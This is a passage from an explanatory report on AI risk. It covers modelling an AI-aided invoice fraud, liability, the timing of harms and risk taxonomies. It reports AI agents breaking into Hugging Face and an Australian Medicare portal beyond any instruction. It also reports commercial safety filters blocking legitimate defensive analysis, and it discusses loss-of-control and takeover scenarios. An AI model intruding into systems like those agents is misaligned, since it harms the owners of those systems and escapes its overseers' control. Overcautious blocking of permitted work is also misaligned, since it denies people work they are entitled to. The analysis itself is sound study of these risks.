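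The invoice fraud is different because the convincing letter it needs can come from this model, a competitor's model or a bilingual accomplice. These alternatives sit under an "or" gate, so the fraud may still go ahead even if one provider blocks every such request.

### One fraud in numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way of putting figures on chains like this. For cyberattacks they estimate four things: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The expected yearly damage is then

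D = N · A · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ) · L,

where N is the number of attackers, A the attempts each makes per year, p₁ to pₖ the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded, and L the loss from one successful attack.

Suppose 200 criminals each attempt the invoice fraud 50 times a year, for a total of 10,000 attempts, and each success costs the victim $50,000. These figures and the ones in the table are invented. The last two columns give the results if every chance is half, or double, the central estimate.

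| Step | Central estimate | Attempts left | If every chance is halved | If every chance is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter is convincing | 40% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| It reaches someone who can pay | 25% | 1,000 | 250 | 4,000 |
| That person pays | 10% | 100 | 12.5 | 800 |
| The bank fails to stop the payment | 40% | 40 | 2.5 | 640 |

The central estimate is 40 successful frauds and $2 million of damage a year. The high figure is four times the low one after the first step and 256 times after the fourth, although no single estimate was wrong by more than a factor of two.

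The number of criminals, the number of attempts and the loss per fraud are also uncertain. If each of the seven quantities could be half or double its central value, the damage could be anywhere from about $16,000 to $256 million, but those extremes require every error to go in the same direction. Murray and colleagues instead ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity, then use a computer to draw values from those ranges many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

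For a simple case, the result can be worked out by hand. Let each quantity have a 90% chance of lying between half and double its central value, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the total then runs from the central estimate divided by F to the central estimate multiplied by F, where

F = 2^√(n + n(n − 1)ρ),

n is the number of quantities and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. If the seven errors are independent, F is about 6.3 and the damage lies between $320,000 and $12.5 million. If the correlation is 0.5, F is about 39 and the range widens to between $51,000 and $78 million. (The formula ignores the small chance that a high draw pushes a probability above 100%.)

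A correlation of that size is plausible, since an analyst who underestimates the next generation of models will probably underestimate both how convincing the letters are and how many the criminals send. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, which they say is rarely justified. Estimating the correlations is laborious, because seven quantities form 21 pairs and ten form 45.

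To separate the model's contribution from the fraud that would have happened anyway, Murray and colleagues estimate a baseline with little or no AI and treat the increase above it, the "uplift", as the effect of AI. If the criminals could write only 10 equally good letters a year without a model, the baseline would be $400,000 and the uplift $1.6 million. The model would account for four-fifths of the damage, entirely by increasing the number of letters. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the method to a range of cyberattacks. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, AI raised the risk across the types of attack studied, but for different reasons. Sometimes attackers could do new things, and sometimes they could do more of the same or needed less skill.

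### Where the numbers run out

Aviation regulators can set a numerical limit on failures and expect manufacturers to meet it, because aircraft parts have a known job and a long record of failures. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explain that these classical methods do not transfer easily to general-purpose AI. The methods assume that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, and nobody can write such a list for a model with open-ended uses.

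The data are also limited. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, can show that a model has an ability, but it is a poor guide to how often people will use that ability to do harm. Incident records often leave out what AI contributed. The baseline for measuring that contribution is disappearing, because once criminals use AI routinely, there will be few attacks without it. Researchers also have not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which risk, so two teams that model the same scenario may produce results that can't be compared.

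Some teams use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These handle dependence better than a simple chain, but the standard version cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent defenders responding to attackers, who then change their methods. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their approach works for diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market, so the most developed quantitative method largely leaves out structural causes.

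Analysts can handle the uncertainty by making less precise estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Murray and colleagues describe, sort risks into bands that each span orders of magnitude. Analysts can also rely more on comparisons than on totals. In the invoice example, halving the rate at which banks let fraudulent payments through would halve the damage, whether the true figure was $300,000 or $12 million. A bank could act on that result without trusting the total. But regulators need the total to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from providers of the most advanced models but doesn't define what that is.

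### Whether the user's choice breaks the chain

In the invoice fraud, the model's output led to a loss only because a person used it to steal. The argument for treating that person as the only cause is that the criminal intended the theft, knew it was illegal and could have stopped at any time, while the provider didn't know the criminal existed. Writing a business letter in Portuguese is also lawful and useful. For similar reasons, courts are reluctant to hold telephone manufacturers responsible for crimes arranged by phone.

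The reply is that the provider could foresee the crime. OpenAI runs filters on its public products to stop them from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, which would make little sense if it thought such use unlikely. Under American negligence law, a later crime does not normally free an earlier party from liability if the danger of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can still be liable if the stranger steals from it.

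Carmakers have faced the same argument. In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia settled claims that their cars were too easy to steal, according to the California Department of Justice. They agreed to install a free security update and to compensate some owners whose cars thieves had damaged, even though the thieves, like the fraudster, had freely chosen to commit a crime. But a settlement is weaker support than a court ruling, and the owners had bought the cars, whereas the Brazilian company in the example has no dealings with the model's provider.

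Foreseeability alone would also make providers responsible for too much, because anyone who sells a tool with thousands of uses can foresee almost every crime in general terms. It seems fairer to ask whether the provider could have made the misuse much harder without unreasonably burdening everyone else. Safeguards can seriously hinder legitimate work, as Hugging Face found during its own investigation. When its staff asked commercial models to analyze records of the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. If providers were liable for every foreseeable misuse, they would have reason to block even more of this defensive work.

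The user's choice is a weaker reason to excuse the company when its system helped to shape that choice. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight American states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. If the states can prove their claims, the user's decision will be part of the harm the chatbot helped to cause. The invoice fraud is different because the criminal had decided to commit it before opening the program.

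Open-weight models add more choices to the chain. A provider publishes the weights, somebody removes the safeguards and shares the altered copy, and a criminal in a third country downloads it. The provider may have foreseen all this, but it cannot recall the weights, so its responsibility would have to rest on the decision to publish them.

Nobody told the AI agents to break into Hugging Face, so no later human choice separates OpenAI from the intrusion. An AI agent has no legal personality and cannot be sued, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies around it. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. An unprecedented attack can still be foreseeable, and Hugging Face wrote that this one matched a scenario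 the industry had been forecasting. The court has yet to decide the harder question of whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions against it.

### Competition as a cause

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. California blames an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The company and the state disagree about fault, but both accounts are consistent with a structural explanation, in which competition pushes every lab to hurry.

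Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave a similar explanation for the death of a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

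In its July statement, OpenAI announced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", which is some evidence of a trade-off between safety and speed at the company. But OpenAI accepted the slower pace once it had decided that the controls were necessary, which counts against the idea that competition left it no choice.

Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption, this intrusion does not look structural, because OpenAI alone could probably have stopped it early by watching its test more closely. But if OpenAI's spokesperson is right about the other labs, the wider risk that some lab's agents will break into some company's systems does look structural, because it would have remained even if OpenAI had been more careful.

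Critics can fairly object that the structural category is too broad. Abbott also has competitors, and so did Boeing when it designed the 737 MAX. If commercial pressure is enough to make a harm structural, most industrial accidents qualify and the label no longer distinguishes anything. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that defends the concept, concedes that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Calling a harm structural can also obscure blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong.

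Zwetsloot and Dafoe avoid part of this objection because they offered a perspective to use alongside the other two, so each incident need not fit only one. Uber's crash can be an accident, the result of a reckless decision and a product of competition at once. But a court or regulator that has to decide who should act needs a narrower meaning, and the most useful one is probably harm that no single party's wrongdoing can explain.

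The simulated labour market of Kim and colleagues comes closer to that than the Hugging Face incident does. No firm had misused its language model, yet about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of the 20 firms. If one firm ranked people independently and still interviewed its top quarter, it would reach about a quarter of those applicants, and the excluded share would fall to about 15%. One firm acting alone can therefore reduce the exclusion. But each firm rejected each excluded applicant only once, and none is responsible for the other 19 rejections.

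Some ordinary products do harm in the same way. Antibiotics work as their makers intend, and doctors usually prescribe them for good reasons, but their widespread use breeds resistant bacteria that spread between countries. When a patient dies of a resistant infection, the cause is not a defective drug. Governments try to prevent such deaths mainly through rules on prescribing and farming, and rely little on product liability.

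## When the harm appears and how long there is to respond

An antibiotic can cause an allergic reaction within minutes of the first dose, while resistant bacteria take years of use by millions of patients to spread. There is also no single answer to how fast general-purpose AI does harm, because "timing" can mean five things: speed of onset, latency, duration, the response window and reversibility. One harm can be fast in some of these respects and slow in others.

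### Five meanings of timing

Speed of onset is how quickly a harm develops once it begins. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, apparently within about an hour. Faulty airbag inflators from the Japanese company Takata burst in a fraction of a second and threw metal fragments at the people in the car.

Latency is the time between the event that causes a harm and the harm's appearance or recognition. Many Takata inflators sat in cars for years while heat and humidity degraded the propellant, so the harm had a long latency but a very fast onset. In the Australian case, the intrusion happened at once, but OpenAI took up to eight weeks to recognise it.

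Duration is how long the harm continues. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and drivers in Algeria, the last country to allow it for cars, could still buy it in 2021. Every week, some ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. If the chatbot makes some of them worse, that harm also has no clear end date.

The response window is the time in which action can still prevent or limit the harm. Abbott could protect a wearer only until that person relied on a faulty sensor, and many American wearers had already done so when the company gave notice. When AI models find a weakness in widely used cryptography, the window lasts until an attacker also finds the weakness and exploits it. That window has to be long enough to replace the cryptography.

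Reversibility is how far people can restore the earlier state. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) assesses it in four steps: containing the harm, regaining control, restoring the technical state and restoring the state of society. The CrowdStrike failure was largely reversible in technical terms, because the company withdrew its faulty update and technicians repaired the computers, but hospitals could not always make up for delayed treatment. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot complete the first step, containing the harm.

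### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In November 2026 a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the June intrusion into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline. An internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at a national health institute. It then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

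| Event | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
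| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | about 19 September | 92 |

Only the first 54 days were latency in the strict sense. For the next 29, OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the Australian government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay. OpenAI had written to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when Coker reported it in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

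The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The intrusion was probably over before anyone could have sent a warning, so a faster warning could only have helped prevent a second breach. The vulnerability was still there when the agency tested for it in September, so another intruder could have used it at any time that summer.

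OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. Makers of ordinary products usually learn of a fault from the people it hurts. In this case the victim hadn't noticed the intrusion, and without the review both OpenAI and the victim might have remained unaware of it for much longer.

### Growth during a delay

A delay does more damage when the number of exposed people is growing. If E₀ people use a product when the harm begins and the number doubles every d months, then after t months the number exposed is

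E(t) = E₀ · 2^(t/d).

Suppose a health chatbot has 5 million users, doubles its user base every six months and has a harmful effect that takes two years to recognise. By then the user base has doubled four times, so 80 million people have been exposed, half of whom joined in the last six months. If the effect appears two years after a person starts using the chatbot, the only cases doctors can see are among the original 5 million users, one-sixteenth of those exposed. The number of cases will keep rising even if the company withdraws the chatbot that day.

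Noticing the harm earlier would greatly reduce the number of people exposed. That number would be 40 million if researchers noticed the harm six months sooner, and 320 million if they noticed it a year later.

No product's user base can keep doubling for long. Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million by October 2025, and four more doublings would exceed the world's population. The formula therefore suits a new service better than an established one. But an established service can expose people faster than any doubling, because most of its users may get a new default model within days of its release.

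### Why nobody can recall released weights

A provider can also withdraw a hosted model within days, because the model runs on computers the provider controls. But anyone who downloads the file containing a model's weights can run the model on suitable hardware without an internet connection or further contact with the developer. They can also make exact copies of the file at almost no cost.

The developer can take down its own download page and ask other sites to remove their copies, which slows the spread of new ones. But it has no list of the existing copies and cannot switch them off. They are also hard to find, because users fine-tune models, compress them or merge them with others, and each of these changes the file. For example, in early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had put them on a public file-sharing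 network. Meta's takedown requests removed some copies from websites, but the model stayed in circulation.

Withdrawing the licence would bind only people who respect it and whom a court can reach. Model weights also don't wear out, so a file of them works as well after ten years as on the first day. Each of Abbott's sensors lasts about two weeks, so the faulty batch would eventually have gone out of use even without a recall.

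However, some risks from a published model shrink over time, even though its release can't be reversed. An old model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities becomes less useful to attackers as programmers fix them, but its skill at writing convincing fake invoices in Portuguese doesn't become outdated in the same way. Publication also has benefits, as Hugging Face found when it needed an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its systems. The developer has to weigh these benefits and risks before publishing, because it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

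### The time needed to replace cryptography

On 2 December 2026 three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves as the companies in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They explained that researchers at each firm had independently found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

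A threat can be serious without being immediate, so the official warnings did not necessarily conflict, although they seemed to. The three agencies jointly announced that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice, quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), called the discoveries "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the confusion rattled markets. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) also concluded that no collapse was imminent, although the companies still recommended a faster switch to the new standards.

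Planning that switch involves comparing three periods. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed the comparison for the threat from quantum computers, but it applies to any future attack on encryption. Let S be how long the data must stay secret, M how long the switch takes, and A how long it will be before an attacker can break the old encryption. The data are safe only if

S + M < A.

If a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and the hospital needs five years to replace its systems, the records are safe only if the attack is more than 25 years away. Finishing the replacement in six months would reduce that requirement only to 20.5 years, because an eavesdropper can store what the hospital has already sent and decrypt it later. A faster switch improves protection much more for a login, which usually has to resist forgery only when it is used.

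Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Many organisations will be slower because they depend on old equipment and on suppliers who must change first. An earlier switch, away from SHA-1, a function used to verify websites and software, took about 12 years. Researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1 in 2005, but major browsers accepted website certificates based on it until 2017.

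Outsiders cannot yet estimate A for the new discoveries. Secrecy probably lengthens the window because attackers have no method to copy, but it also prevents defenders elsewhere from checking which of their systems need attention most urgently. It works only until somebody else makes the same discovery, which the companies apparently consider possible, since they point out that other countries have research labs too.

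This risk came from a mathematical weakness that existed before either company did, not from a product defect. The companies' models worked as intended when they exposed it. They brought the discovery forward, which gives defenders time to respond but helps attackers if defenders don't use it.

### Harm with no beginning or end

Unlike the Medicare breach and the cryptography disclosure, some harms cannot be dated. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for ongoing harms that are mild for each person but affect a large population, with no clear start or end and no single incident to isolate. They give psychological harm from conversations with AI as an example.

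The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company initially estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users (560,000 of 800 million) and one message in 10,000 show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". Gomez and colleagues include suicidal ideation in this group, but OpenAI counted it separately, estimating that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

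The 0.07% is a measure of how common the signs are. It does not establish that ChatGPT caused them, since psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots and some people who have them will use any popular service. OpenAI also warned that its detection produces false positives and that its estimates may change materially. For rare conditions even a small error rate matters. Suppose that 0.05% of users really show such signs, that the system detects 80% of them, and that it wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.07% of users, or about 320,000 correctly and 240,000 by mistake, while missing another 80,000. (These rates are invented; OpenAI did not publish its own.)

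A weekly share also doesn't show how long episodes last. When the level is steady, the number of people affected in any week equals the number of new episodes per week multiplied by their average length in weeks. If all 560,000 flags were correct and episodes lasted four weeks on average, 140,000 would begin each week, or about 7.3 million a year. If they lasted 26 weeks on average, about 1.1 million would begin each year. The published percentage fits both cases, although the scale of the problem and the care people need would be very different.

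OpenAI considered these conversations serious enough to retrain the model, and estimated that the update led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in challenging mental health conversations. But no particular week stands out as the time to raise the alarm. A supervisor would have to watch for changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

### Complexity and response time

In *The Politics of Governing Risk*, a chapter of a book on how states and insurers share risk, Pauly (2025) classifies global risks by their complexity and by the timeline of the disasters they threaten. Pauly argues that as risks become more complex and their timelines lengthen, markets can do less and governments have to collaborate more. Tran adapts this classification into four categories for AI, based on how complex a risk is and how long an effective response takes, including repair and compensation.

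| | Short response time | Long response time |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | Ordinary injury or property damage; a firm's loss from a chatbot's invented answer | An accident at a nuclear power station |
| High complexity | A global financial crisis; an error in AI-assisted control of nuclear weapons | Environmental degradation; gradual loss of reliable public information |

Tran gives no separate AI example to match the nuclear accident. A biased scoring tool used by one lender might fit if it wrongly rejected applicants for years before anyone noticed, because the lender and the applicants would be easy to identify.

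The response-time scale combines several of the five notions. A reactor can explode in seconds, but the contamination lasts for decades, so the accident's place in the table reflects duration rather than onset. Pauly (2025), in *Global Challenges and the Frontier of Insurability*, groups pandemics with climate change and biodiversity loss because all three take a long time to govern, although a new virus can circle the world in weeks. This grouping makes sense for an insurer or a treasury, which needs to know how long it will be paying, but is less useful to an engineer deciding how quickly to shut down a system.

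Tran claims that AI fits no single category, and the cases support this. The Medicare breach involved one company, one agency and a vulnerability that staff could confirm within days. A psychotic episode is a short, simple emergency for the person's doctor, but such episodes among 800 million users are a complex, long-term problem. The cryptography disclosure is harder to place because an attack could be sudden, but preventing one takes years and involves almost every sector.

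But the claim compares a whole technology with particular risks, which weakens it. An allergic reaction to an antibiotic is a simple, short-term harm, while antibiotic resistance is a complex, long-term one, so one ordinary drug also falls into two categories. Finance, which Tran treats as a field where risks cluster, covers both insurance on a single house and a worldwide banking crisis.

Tran argues more convincingly that AI harms can move between categories. Retraining and interaction with users can turn a rare error into a common one, and small errors can build up unnoticed in systems that stay in use for years. Airbag inflators also deteriorate, but their makers do not alter them every few months while they are in use. The classification therefore works better for individual harms than for AI as a whole, and it has to be repeated when a model changes.

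### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a fast and a slow path to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. In the usual, "decisive" account, a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt, large-scale event, as in the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so. In Kasirzadeh's alternative, "accumulative" account, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

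The two paths differ in mechanism as well as speed. In the paperclip story, one system reaches into every part of the economy and removes the checks on its own growth. On the accumulative path, separate AI systems each disturb one part of society, such as the labour market or public debate, and the disturbances reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

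On this path, the time to respond can run out long before the catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on similar slow risks, traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that choices made soon may decide whether humanity ends up on such a path, even if the decline takes a long time. Some sceptics rely on people having chances to step in before a disaster, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2026) calls the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". Slow accumulation offers more of these chances than a sudden takeover would, but few of them look urgent when they come.

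To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but most economies recovered within a few years, which counts against the idea that such a disruption is irreversible.

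Another objection is that nobody can track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage because it directs attention to warning signs and critical thresholds that a simpler story would miss. That is a good reason to monitor how risks interact, but it does not show that the thresholds exist or where they lie. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to test the model with historical data and simulations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) likewise presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence.

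Another weakness of the 2040 story is the size of its trigger. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario is also largely a decisive catastrophe. The two types may be better understood as ends of a scale, from harm due mainly to the size of the final blow to harm due mainly to the fragility of the society it hits. The distinction still has practical value. For sudden catastrophes, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, and for accumulating ones, many specialised monitors that share data.

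### The asbestos objection

Critics can reply that none of this is unique to AI, and asbestos is their best example. Manufacturers around the world put it in insulation, roofing and car brakes. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to workplace exposure to asbestos. Many victims cannot tell whose asbestos they inhaled, and by the time they fall ill, the manufacturer may be bankrupt and the deadline for a claim may have passed.

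Companies and governments had decades to respond to the harm from asbestos but failed to act, so slow recognition was only part of the problem. British investigators had documented lung disease in asbestos workers by 1930, and researchers in South Africa linked the mineral to mesothelioma in 1960. World production kept rising until the late 1970s, Britain did not ban the last type until 1999, and some countries still use asbestos.

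The objection refutes any claim that long latency, worldwide spread or irreversibility sets AI apart. Asbestos, for example, is a more extreme case of long latency. No AI harm has a documented delay of decades, but this is weak reassurance. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots only since the early 2020s, so a harm that takes 20 years to appear could not have appeared yet.

Asbestos was in one way easier to identify as a cause of harm. Mesothelioma is rare and asbestos causes most cases, so doctors who know the connection can usually infer the cause from the diagnosis. A psychotic episode or a refused insurance claim has many possible causes, so it is harder to trace to an AI system.

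The clearest remaining difference is pace. If the use of a material doubles every ten years and its harm takes 40 years to recognise, 16 times as many people are exposed at recognition as at the start, the same ratio as for the health chatbot. The chatbot's use doubles 20 times as fast, but governments don't act 20 times as fast in response. If a legislature needs one more year to act, exposure to the material rises by about 7%, while the chatbot's user base quadruples.

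Hosted AI is also faster to repair. A provider can change a model for all its users in days, while asbestos remains in old buildings until workers remove it. Open-weight models lack this advantage, because they can spread as quickly as other software and, like asbestos, remain in use long after their makers stop supplying them.

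## What the main risk taxonomies classify, and what they miss

Regulators, companies and researchers keep lists of AI risks, or taxonomies, so that they know what to test for and watch. Some taxonomies sort risks by outcome, such as lost jobs or damaged elections. Others sort them by cause, by the stage of a model's life at which they arise, or by who is accountable. The same harm can therefore have a different label in each taxonomy, and the label may not show how many borders the harm crossed, how long its causal chain was or how late anyone noticed it.

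An expanded version of the invoice fraud is a useful test case. An American company publishes the weights of a new model. Two months later, someone in a second country shares a copy without the safeguards. A year after that, a gang in a third country uses the copy to send false invoices in faultless Portuguese to 2,000 firms in Brazil. Some firms pay and discover the fraud three months later, when their accountants close the books. This invented case involves four countries, and 17 months pass between the model's publication and the discovery of the fraud.

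### Thirteen outcomes and fifty sources

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic review of systemic risk in the EU's sense. The team found 1,781 documents in three academic databases. After removing duplicates, three researchers independently screened the remaining 1,452 by title and abstract, and the team analysed 86. It drew up 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. It also listed 50 sources of risk, or contributing factors, such as biased training data and algorithmic monoculture.

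Most of the categories name something that AI could damage, but "irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts, and "governance" describes a failure to prevent it. A permanent collapse in employment would fit under both "economy" and "irreversible change".

Uuk and colleagues record what the academic literature treats as systemic risks, without judging whether those risks are plausible. They list the categories alphabetically because their relative importance may vary between contexts and over time. They compiled the list from a rapid reading of documents, many of which had not been peer reviewed. Their search terms included "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk", which probably favoured writing about extreme outcomes. They also conclude that systemic risks usually accumulate, much as climate change does, and seldom have a single source, but they do not use this finding about timing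 and causation to sort the risks.

The review was partly meant to inform EU guidance, which eventually named four risks instead of 13. Later research has shifted from listing outcomes to defining what makes an outcome systemic. Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria: the scale and scope of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses, irreversibility, and complexity that lets effects cascade. By these criteria, the invoice fraud is mostly a set of individual losses that someone could in principle repay. It would become a collective harm if Brazilian firms stopped trusting genuine invoices from abroad.

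### What "timing" means in the MIT repository

The largest collection of AI risks is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group extracted risks from existing frameworks into a database that it keeps updating. The fourth version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The current paper, from March 2026, covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Uuk and Slattery co-authored each other's papers, so agreement between the two lists is not independent confirmation.

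The repository has two taxonomies. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation form one subdomain, numbered 4.3 in the paper but 4.2 on the project's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The causal taxonomy instead asks three things about each risk:

| | Options | Share of coded risks |
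|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI / human / other | 42% / 38% / 21% |
| Intent: was the outcome expected? | Intentional / unintentional / other | 35% / 35% / 30% |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment / after deployment / other | 13% / 62% / 25% |

"Other" covers mixed and unclear cases, including risks from the interaction of people and AI. "Intentional" covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which is broader than its ordinary meaning. A company that released a chatbot for profit, expecting it to harm some users, would count as causing that harm intentionally.

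"Timing" has this narrow meaning because the causal taxonomy describes what comes before a harm. Slattery and colleagues adapted it from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's classification of the ways an AI system can become dangerous. For that purpose, it helps to know whether the danger arises during development, when the developer can still change the model, or in use. But the label doesn't indicate when people get hurt. A wrong answer that injures a reader within a minute and a psychological harm that takes 20 years to appear would both be "post-deployment".

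The distinction still has some value. Slattery and colleagues warn that concentrating on deployed systems may lead people to overlook threats from development. Two incidents in 2026 support this warning. An unreleased prototype took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and an internal agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Only 13% of the risks in the database are assigned to the development stage.

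Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that developers now deploy, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles, which blurs the line between before and after deployment. Published weights blur it further, because somebody can retrain a model that is already in use elsewhere. *Astra* (2026), a newer scheme with the same three axes, divides timing into development, deployment and usage. It would separate the gang's misuse from a badly planned launch, but it would still give the same label to a fraud discovered in a day and one discovered after a year.

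### Eight emerging risks, four named ones and a test of accountability

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort eight risks into three categories:

- malicious use, which covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks;
- malfunctions, which cover unreliable performance and loss of control;
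- systemic risks, which cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

This classification resembles the division into misuse, accident and structure. It classifies risks by two different principles, since malicious use and malfunction are causes, while "systemic" describes how a harm arises from widespread use. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included.

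The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a practical purpose, which is to help providers of the most advanced models comply with the AI Act. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake prepared its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the reward a strong incentive: regulators will presume that firms following the Code comply with the Act. Every signatory must assess four risks:

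- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes such attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

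Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the broad kinds of harm named in the Act's definition, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights. Such a risk counts as systemic only if it meets the definition's other conditions, including the link to the most advanced capabilities.

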